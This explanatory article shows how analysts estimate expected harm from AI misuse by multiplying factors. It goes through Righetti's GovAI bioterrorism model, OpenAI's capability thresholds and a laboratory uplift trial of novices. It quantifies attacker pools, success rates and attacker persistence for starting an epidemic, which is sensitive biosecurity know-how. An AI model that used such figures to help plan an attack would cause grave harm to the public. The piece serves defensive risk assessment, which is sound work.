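# Estimating expected harm from AI misuse factor by factor

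## Expected harm as a product of factors

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for instance to prepare a biological attack or break into a company's computers. Analysts usually measure how much damage a system could add by estimating its effect on *expected harm*, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. They usually state it per year, in deaths or dollars. AI has clearly contributed to too few attacks to estimate this figure from past records, so analysts break it into quantities they can estimate separately: how many people could attack, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. A *factor chain* is a model that calculates expected harm by multiplying such quantities. Nuclear engineers and counter-terrorism planners used similar models long before anyone applied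 them to AI.

### What a test score leaves out

AI developers mostly run *capability evaluations*, which test what an AI system can do or help a person do, rather than estimate expected harm. The most common kind is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score different systems. Suppose a model solves 40% of the hacking exercises in a benchmark. That score doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, whether they would have attacked anyway, what defences they would meet or what their victims would lose. A successor that solves 80% might add no harm if attackers already had the skills that the extra tasks require. Even a gain of five percentage points might add a great deal of harm if it covered the one step at which most attacks fail.

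*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), written with power stations and transport in mind, distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the danger turns into loss. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It argues that capabilities are only the source of the risk, and that analyses of capability often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm comes about.

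Developers nonetheless tie their safety decisions largely to capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers extra precautions, as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out two such levels. "High" covers capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" covers capability that could introduce unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model needs *safeguards*, measures such as refusals, monitoring and account bans that stop a model from helping attackers, even during development.

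On 1 September 2026, OpenAI put a model at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model, Astra, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them when given suitable tools and access. It can do this against many well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. To estimate harm from this ability, an analyst would also need to know who could get access to it, how often they would use it against someone, and what the victims would lose.

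OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It attaches no probabilities to that definition, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that graded developers' frameworks, gave it 0% for stating tolerable risk as severity times probability. OpenAI's description of the ability can also be vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The number of potential attackers differs ten-thousandfold between those two readings. The wording may change, since Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

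Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a limit on harm itself a *risk threshold*. They give the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. US aviation has a similar rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but they advise companies to rely primarily on capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They add that a numerical limit could tempt a company to produce artificially low estimates.

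The recommended use of risk thresholds is mainly indirect. A company decides how much risk it will accept, then works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and sets its capability thresholds accordingly. This requires a model that links capabilities to harm, and a chain of factors is about the simplest one available.

### The four factors

An attack scenario combines a kind of attacker, a method and a kind of target: say, criminal groups who use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small firms. For one scenario the formula is

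expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × success probability × consequence

and for several scenarios the analyst adds up the products:

H = Σᵢ (Nᵢ × rᵢ × pᵢ × cᵢ)

where N is the number of actors in scenario i, r their yearly attempts, p the success probability and c the consequence. Murray and colleagues build their models of cyberattacks from these same four factors. *Uplift* is the change that AI assistance causes in any one of them, or in expected harm as a whole.

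The *actor pool*, N, is the number of people or groups who could carry out the given kind of attack. It grows when a model supplies a skill that someone with a motive lacked, as when a fraudster who cannot program uses it to build working malware.

The *attempt rate*, r, is the number of attacks that an actor in the pool starts per year. For very rare attacks, analysts use the probability that the actor starts at least one in a year. Uplift may come from speed alone. For example, a group that needed two months to prepare an intrusion and now needs one can try twice as often. Murray and colleagues separate the attempt rate from the number of actors because AI could increase the number of actors by drawing new people into crime, and the attempt rate by helping existing criminals work faster.

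*Success probability*, p, is the chance that an attempt, once begun, reaches its harmful outcome. It usually covers several steps, all of which must succeed, so the analyst multiplies together the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. An attack whose three steps succeed 50%, 20% and 20% of the time succeeds overall in 2% of cases. If AI raises one of the 20% steps to 30%, the overall probability rises to 3%. If attackers already complete a step 90% of the time, AI can improve it very little, so Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift for steps with a baseline above 85%. Defenders can lower success probability through *interdiction*, which means stopping an attack after it has begun, for example by supplier screening or police action.

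*Consequence*, c, is the harm done by one successful attack. AI might raise it by helping extortionists pick richer victims and negotiate larger ransoms.

Developers describe in words the same channels that the builder of a factor chain must quantify. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk of cyber offence partly by lower barriers to entry for malicious actors, which affect the size of the actor pool, and partly by greater potential impact, including through "attack scaling".

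### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a thousand actors each make an attempt every two years on average, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $10 million. Suppose AI assistance then raises each of these four factors somewhat.

| Factor | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
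| Success probability | 2% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Consequence per success | $10 million | 1.2 | $12 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | 2.592 | $259.2 million |

Without AI, there are 500 attempts a year and ten successes, which cost $100 million in total. With AI, there are 720 attempts a year and an average of 21.6 successes, which cost $12 million each, or about $259 million in total. The uplift in expected harm is about $159 million a year.

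Now suppose the analyst has test results only for success probability and leaves the other factors unchanged. The total is then $150 million and the uplift $50 million, less than a third of the full uplift. Each of the three omitted increases is only 20%, but they compound to 73%, more than the 50% increase the tests measured. Compounding also makes it hard to attribute the added harm to individual factors. Taken one at a time, the four changes would add $20 million, $20 million, $50 million and $20 million, or $110 million in total. The remaining $49 million appears only when the changes happen together, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it among the factors.

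Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, which is disputable. It also ignores *displacement*, in which attackers switch methods or targets when costs or chances of success change.

The estimate also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. *Marginal risk* is the expected harm that one model adds, given everything else already available. If criminals could already use a slightly weaker model that brings yearly harm to $240 million, the new model's marginal risk is about $19 million, even though the harm with AI exceeds the harm without it by $159 million. Releasing an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anybody can download, is especially hard to reverse because the developer can no longer enforce safeguards on the copies.

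### Baselines, trials and ranges

The *baseline* is the value of a factor, or of the whole estimate, without the AI assistance under assessment. Murray and colleagues derive their baselines from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist then reviews the estimates. To test this review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers catch planted errors, but it comes from a single expert and doesn't show much about how accurate the other nine were.

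An *uplift trial* is an experiment that compares people who work on a task with an AI system to people who work on it without one. The difference between the groups directly measures uplift on that task, while a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of it. However, trials are expensive, and Murray and colleagues note that a trial's results apply to one model and go out of date quickly.

A *credible interval* is a range that, in the estimator's judgement, contains the true value with a stated probability. An expert who gives a 90% credible interval of 1% to 4% for the probability of success is 90% confident that the true value lies in that range. Probability in this sense is a degree of belief, and Kaplan and Garrick defended its use for rare events. In their example, someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident of a win as of drawing a number no higher than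 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a random value for each factor from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the products is the range for the final estimate. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that each factor in the no-AI example lies between one third of its central value and three times that value. Multiplying the four lowest values gives $1.2 million and multiplying the four highest gives $8.1 billion, but the four factors are seldom all that low or all that high at once. If they vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the simulated products fall between about $11 million and $900 million. The mean is about $244 million, well above the $100 million obtained from the central values, because high draws raise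 the average more than low draws reduce it.

### From reactors to terrorism

For Kaplan and Garrick, analysing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The answers form a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole list, so they would not have considered the mean sufficient. The US nuclear industry and its regulator adopted this definition, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014).

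Kaplan and Garrick found the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading, since it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. The thousand criminals above can be compared with another invented scenario, in which ten groups each have a 10% chance per year of starting an attack, and each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding and causing $10 billion in damage. Expected harm is again $100 million a year, but the criminals do roughly that much damage every year, while the ten groups do none in about 99 years out of 100. Kaplan and Garrick therefore preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of exceeding it. The Monte Carlo range does not replace that curve, because in the version that Murray and colleagues use, it reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors and leaves out random variation in harm from year to year. They also concede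 that their method probably understates the total where a few extreme events account for much of the harm.

Critics of early reactor studies also objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for everything nobody had thought of, with a probability that takes into account that no such event has yet occurred. The absence of such events is weaker evidence with AI than with a mature technology, because AI systems change from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios leans towards historically common attacks, but defend it because they look only twelve months ahead.

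Security analysts also express risk as a product of factors. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis et al., 2005), written to help US officials divide security grants among cities, defines terrorism risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that somebody attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage, and consequence is the expected damage if it does. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 articles and reports and found that the literature centers on these three terms. The AI version keeps consequence, renames vulnerability "success probability", and splits threat into actors and attempts.

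RAND judges that threat is probably the most uncertain term, because it depends on the goals, motives and capabilities of people who hide them. Engineers can study vulnerability directly, and models of weapons effects and natural disasters help with estimating consequences. Threat is also hard to estimate for AI misuse. Murray and colleagues ask experts to infer numbers of actors and attempts from benchmark results, but the experts have to guess how criminals will respond to a new tool, which no benchmark task tests. Willis and colleagues dealt with the uncertainty by taking estimates of each city's risk under three different assumptions about threat and combining them into a single estimate that understated the cities' shares of the risk as little as possible across all three.

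## A lone attacker and an epidemic: the GovAI bioterrorism model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a factor chain for one scenario, in which a single person or a group of at most five makes a virus and releases it to start an epidemic. He wrote the report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. No terrorist has started one, so nobody can estimate the probability by counting past cases. The model leaves out states, larger organisations, and agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. Righetti therefore suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given ability.

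The model multiplies six quantities:

expected yearly deaths = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Radicalisation is the attempt rate, here the chance that a person spends at least a month of a given year trying to turn a virus into a weapon. Laboratory success, operational success and escalation together make up the success probability. Righetti estimates the factors separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford to try, and adds up the results for the three groups.

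### The six factors

These are his central values without AI, with 90% credible intervals in brackets. The last two factors are the same for all three groups.

| Factor | Laboratory PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
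| Operational success | 67% (40–100%) | 33% (10–70%) | 33% (10–70%) |
| Radicalisation, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Escalation | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

The estimate of the number of actors has some of the best evidence behind it. Righetti started from American degree statistics, which show about 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. He multiplied these by the number of graduating classes still of working age, with a discount because earlier classes were smaller and learned older techniques. He then removed people who couldn't afford the equipment and multiplied by about 3.5 to scale the US figure to the world. This gave roughly 100,000 PhDs, which he raised to 150,000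 after comparing it with private sources.

Laboratory success is the share of a group who would succeed in making a known virus about as difficult to make as influenza, if they had the equipment and the police did not interfere. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed sharply. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. At the time, no public study had measured how novices perform in the laboratory. He found only one explicit estimate, in a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in which twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance.

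*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provided a larger set of opinions, from a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts' median answers imply a success rate of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates, though individual answers differ by several orders of magnitude. Righetti also looked at error rates in other skilled work. If a procedure has 14 difficult steps and a 3% chance of a mistake at each, as in one study of surgery, everything goes right about 65% of the time. Such comparisons suggested about 13% for PhDs and 0.02% for STEM graduates, but he used them only as a rough check. The model's 20% and 1% are his own judgement after weighing all of this.

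Operational success covers the steps a laboratory trial would leave out, such as obtaining restricted material, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti drew on records of other plots to estimate it. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals who sought biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases. He also considered 23 elaborate heists, of which five failed, and 32 plots against American presidents, of which two injured their target. The comparisons suggest a success rate of about 20% for novices in general. He raised that figure because anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable. Simply multiplying the two success rates for novices in general would miss this dependence.

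The report's summary table labels this factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the arithmetic works only if it is the share who succeed. In a more detailed table, 33,000 PhDs pass the laboratory stage and 22,000 of them, or two thirds, also pass the operational stage. Righetti also explains that he gave PhDs the higher figure because they can offer more convincing reasons for their work. Taking the label literally would put PhDs at 36% of the risk without AI, when the correct figure is about 70%. For the other two groups, the report gives 33% in the summary table, 26% in later tables and 50% in the text, while the head counts imply about 40%. The calculations below use 33%.

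Further research is less likely to narrow the estimate for radicalisation than for any other factor. In a database of terrorist incidents, Righetti found 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and considered which of them might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. This suggested about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested 0.1 per million. The survey gave much higher rates, up to 100 per million for PhDs, but Righetti thought some answers were unreasonably high and treated them as an upper bound. He set the rate for PhDs ten times higher than for STEM graduates because PhDs are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success.

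If these rates hold for everybody in each group, and not only for those able to succeed, about 2.6 people a year worldwide make a serious start, two of them without a STEM degree. The 13 known cases, which involve biological agents of any kind, amount to only 0.4 a year. Undetected attempts might explain the gap. In the United States, for example, public records show an incident with the poison ricin about once every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

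Escalation is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. Righetti published less of his reasoning here for security reasons. His estimate multiplies a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. Survey respondents split into two camps over whether any suitable virus is known, so he gave their answers little weight.

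Righetti based his estimate of the death toll on natural epidemics, which historians have documented well. Most of the estimates he compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million, so much depends on how an analyst treats a handful of extreme events. He chose a range from the death toll of an Ebola-scale outbreak to somewhat below that of COVID-19.

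### Attackers who give up

The laboratory success rate depends on how long attackers persevere, because a novice who works on a virus for a year is more likely to succeed than one who gives up after six weeks. Righetti assumes that about half of attackers persist through each doubling of effort. Of those who put in one month, half would work for at least two months, a quarter for at least four, and 1/*t* for at least *t* months. He is unsure what share persist through each doubling, and his range is 35% to 70%.

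The evidence is thin, but different sources roughly agree. Rose Hadshar, who compiled case histories for the report, examined 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and judged that at least 46% lasted three months and at least 23% lasted a year. Of 14 plots by lone attackers since 2001, mostly with explosives, at least 67% lasted three months, but only 7% are known to have lasted a year. The true figures may be higher, since many of these plots ended in arrest before the plotters could give up. As a check, Righetti looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. He suspects that attackers give up on biology partly because easier weapons exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, turned to the nerve gas sarin after failing with biological agents.

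Combining this curve with the median survey answers about success after 3, 6 and 12 months of work reproduces his 1% for STEM graduates. The calculation groups attackers by how long they last, multiplies each group's share by its chance of success and adds up the results.

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | taken as 0 | 0 |
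| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

Using the survey's figures for perseverance, Righetti estimates that the 8% who keep going for a year account for 63% of the successes, and that everyone who works for at least six months accounts for 85%.

AI that helped only the most persistent attackers would therefore have a limited effect. Even if every STEM graduate who worked for a year succeeded, the success rate for the whole group would reach only about 8.4%. To raise it further, AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit within three to six months, which Righetti describes as a comparatively high bar.

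AI might do this by speeding up the work. In one of his examples, ten people are willing to work for a month, and two of them would work for three months. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, while three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. On average, 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets everyone make three attempts in the first month, then even though nobody is willing to work longer, the average rises to five.

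Righetti applies the same curve to all three groups, though he acknowledges that PhDs may persist longer because they have more reason to think they will succeed.

### The two AI thresholds

To connect the model with capability evaluations, Righetti defines two test results that would show that AI had lowered a barrier.

An AI system reaches the "Lab Coach" threshold if, in a randomised trial, it increases the success rate of STEM graduates by 10 percentage points. Success means making an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. The system reaches the "Ops Coach" threshold if STEM graduates who use it for two weeks can write an attack plan that scores an average of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory", from judges appointed by the US national security community. In an earlier RAND exercise, teams of three with only the internet scored about 3.5, or "problematic".

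Righetti then raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for everybody else. Only the increase for STEM graduates follows from the trial; the other two are his guesses about how much a system that good would help people it was not tested on. He also doubles the attempt rate for the two groups without doctorates, reasoning that more people would try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. This increase is also a judgement, as neither test measured attempt rates.

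In Righetti's model, reaching the Ops Coach threshold does not change the operational success rate, because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. AI helps with planning, but it also gets less exceptional people through the laboratory stage, and they would fail more often at the next stage without that help.

These are the simulated results, before any safeguards, with the median estimates of the eleven people who reviewed the model:

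| | Without AI | Both thresholds reached |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make and use a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

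The probability of an epidemic rises from about one in 670 years to one in 95. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths per year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of $8.75 million per life. These figures come from the full report, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The report's web page gives older ones: a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion.

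Righetti also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps identify more dangerous viruses. He raises the probability of escalation to 30% and the death toll per epidemic to 10 million, which brings the yearly probability to 1.3% and expected deaths to 52,000. Nearly all of the further increase in deaths comes from the larger toll.

Righetti seems to apply the trial result to too many attackers. Participants in the trial work for three months, but by his own curve only about a third of real attackers would last that long. Raising the success rate of that third by ten percentage points would raise the whole group's rate by about three points, yet he adds all ten. Adding ten would be justified only if AI raised success by some 30 points among attackers who work for at least three months, or else helped many of those who quit sooner. Either is possible, but the trial he describes would not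 show it.

### Which group accounts for the risk

The published totals hide a large change in who the likely attacker is. It becomes visible when one multiplies the central values for each group separately:

| Group | Able to succeed, no AI | Yearly probability | Share of risk | Able to succeed, with AI | Yearly probability | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory PhDs | 20,100 | 0.121% | 70% | 40,200 | 0.241% | 18% |
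| STEM graduates | 66,000 | 0.040% | 23% | 726,000 | 0.871% | 63% |
| Others | 66,000 | 0.013% | 8% | 660,000 | 0.264% | 19% |
| Total | 152,100 | 0.173% | | 1,426,200 | 1.376% | |

The PhD row without AI, for example, starts with 150,000 × 20% × 67% = 20,100 people. Each year 0.3 per million of them try, with a 20% chance of an epidemic. If operational success in the other groups were 26% instead of 33%, the PhDs' share would be 74% without AI and 21% with it. Righetti's simulated medians for the yearly chance of an attack without AI are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for others, so the PhDs' share is again 70%.

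PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model and, without AI, 13% of those able to succeed, so they would account for 13% of the baseline risk if all three groups were equally likely to try. They account for most of it because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates and thirty times as likely as everyone else. The finding that experts are currently the main danger therefore depends on attempt rates, for which the evidence is some of the weakest.

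With AI, the risk from PhDs doubles, while the risk from STEM graduates grows 22-fold and the risk from everybody else 20-fold. One reason is that a success rate of 20% can rise at most fivefold, while a rate of 1% can rise a hundredfold, and there are over a hundred times as many STEM graduates as PhDs for AI to help. The other reason is that the attempt rate doubles. If it stayed the same, the total risk with AI would be 0.81% a year, and PhDs would account for 30% of it. Almost half of the increase in risk therefore depends on a guess about how many more people would attempt an attack.

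Changing only laboratory success among STEM graduates, the factor that the Lab Coach trial measures, raises the total from 0.17% to 0.57%, a third of the full increase. If the trial result adds three percentage points to their success rate instead of ten, and Righetti's other values stay the same, the total with AI is about 0.8%. The factors compound similarly in his own simulations. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

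Righetti uses a 20% chance of escalation for all the groups. Among reviewers, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the chance differs from group to group. If viruses made by novices are less likely to spread, for instance because novices choose or prepare them badly, the risk would shift towards novices less than the table suggests.

Righetti built partly on the 2020 paper *Who Should We Fear More*, in which Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked whether many weak attackers or a few powerful ones pose the greater danger. In their risk-chain model, an attacker has to pass several independent steps, and attackers with more power, meaning skill and resources, are more likely to pass each one. Weak attackers are far more numerous, but Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack does happen, the perpetrator is likely to be powerful, because weak attackers' lower chances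 of passing each step multiply along the chain.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 experts each have an 80% chance of passing each step, and 100,000 novices each have a 20% chance. About 26 experts and 6 novices would get through six steps, but if there were only three steps, about 51 experts and 800 novices would. Removing steps helps both groups, but it helps novices so much more that they become the main danger. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds.

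AI has much the same effect in Righetti's model, since it makes the hardest step for novices easier and shifts the risk towards them. But the two models differ on why experts pose the greater risk without AI. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, experts are more likely to complete the chain of steps. In Righetti's, there are so many novices that capable novices outnumber capable PhDs even without AI, and PhDs pose the greater risk only because a larger share of them try. Sandberg and Nelson wanted a general result and included governments among their attackers, while Righetti wanted yearly probabilities for individuals and had to put a number on every factor.

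### Medians, means and reviewers

Multiplying the central values in the table above gives higher figures than Righetti's simulation. The yearly probability is modestly higher (0.17% against 0.15% without AI, 1.38% against 1.05% with it). Deaths come to about 4,300 a year without AI and 34,000 with it, more than twice the published 2,000 and 14,000.

Much of the difference seems to come from the death toll. Righetti gives the toll a range of 0.1 to 10 million and assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This curve has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so his central value of 2.5 million is close to the mean. But his published results are medians of the simulation. With a toll of 1 million, the published probabilities give 1,500 and 10,500 deaths a year, much closer to what he reports.

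Expected harm is a mean, but Righetti reports a median. Each run of the simulation produces an expected yearly death toll for one set of assumptions, and he gives the middle result. The mean over all runs must be a good deal higher. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread that matches his intervals, the mean would be about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 57,000 with it. An analyst who compares his median of 14,000 with another estimate should check whether that estimate is also a median.

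Righetti concludes that AI past both thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition depends only on the size of a harm, while 14,000 deaths a year is an average over many years in which nothing happens and rare years in which perhaps a million people die. An epidemic that killed a million people would be severe by that definition with or without AI, and in this model AI mainly changes how likely such an epidemic is.

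To check his judgement, Righetti recruited six subject experts, chosen to include people with different published views, and five superforecasters. He paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400 and advised them to spend about five hours on the task. They gave ranges for every factor, saw the estimate the model produced from their answers, and then gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's. They then read a summary of one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

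The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's figures, but this is weaker support than it looks because they had read a draft of his reasoning before answering, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. In several cases, two reviewers gave 90% intervals for the same factor that didn't overlap. The ranges around the medians also widen further along the chain, from about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people to two for the probability of an epidemic and three for deaths.

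The subject experts alone estimated a smaller effect from AI than Righetti did. Their median for the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with his 981,000, and their yearly probability of an epidemic rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. Their median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 to only 7,000 a year, with a range of 500 to 550,000. One reviewer doubted that AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all.

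## What a laboratory trial with novices says about the probability of success

Righetti had no public study to draw on when he estimated how often novices would succeed in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, has since reported one. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran this uplift trial with 153 people in the summer of 2025. Earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and they had at most ten participants or were short.

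### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The participants came from around Boston. Most were undergraduates, half studied biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

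All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to groups. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Three "core" tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus (here, a harmless one). The other two tasks were pipetting, which came first as preparation, and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues had registered in advance that their main outcome would be the share of participants who succeeded at all three core tasks.

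| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

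### Nine successes

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9. At the top of that range, AI would have roughly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%.

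The organisers had expected far more successes, with rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate actually observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be statistically significant under the trial's own test. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends that uplift studies make clear what they do and do not have the power to show, especially when the sample is small.

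The trial is more informative about large effects. The top of the confidence interval is below Righetti's threshold of a 10-point gain, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of it. The comparison is rough, because most participants had not graduated, they had eight weeks instead of three months, and they made a virus generally considered simpler than influenza.

AI helps novices much more in studies done entirely on computers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this trial with one in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Hong and colleagues offer some reasons for the gap. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly, and novices may not have been able to recognise the errors.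 Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. However, people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

### Why the gain per task does not compound

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after the fact, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered outcome. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are somewhat alike, so results from tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill.

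Under the model, success on a "typical" task of this kind is an estimated 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. For completing the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The paper's abstract gives the interval for a typical task, while Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for a wider audience, gives the one for the core sequence.

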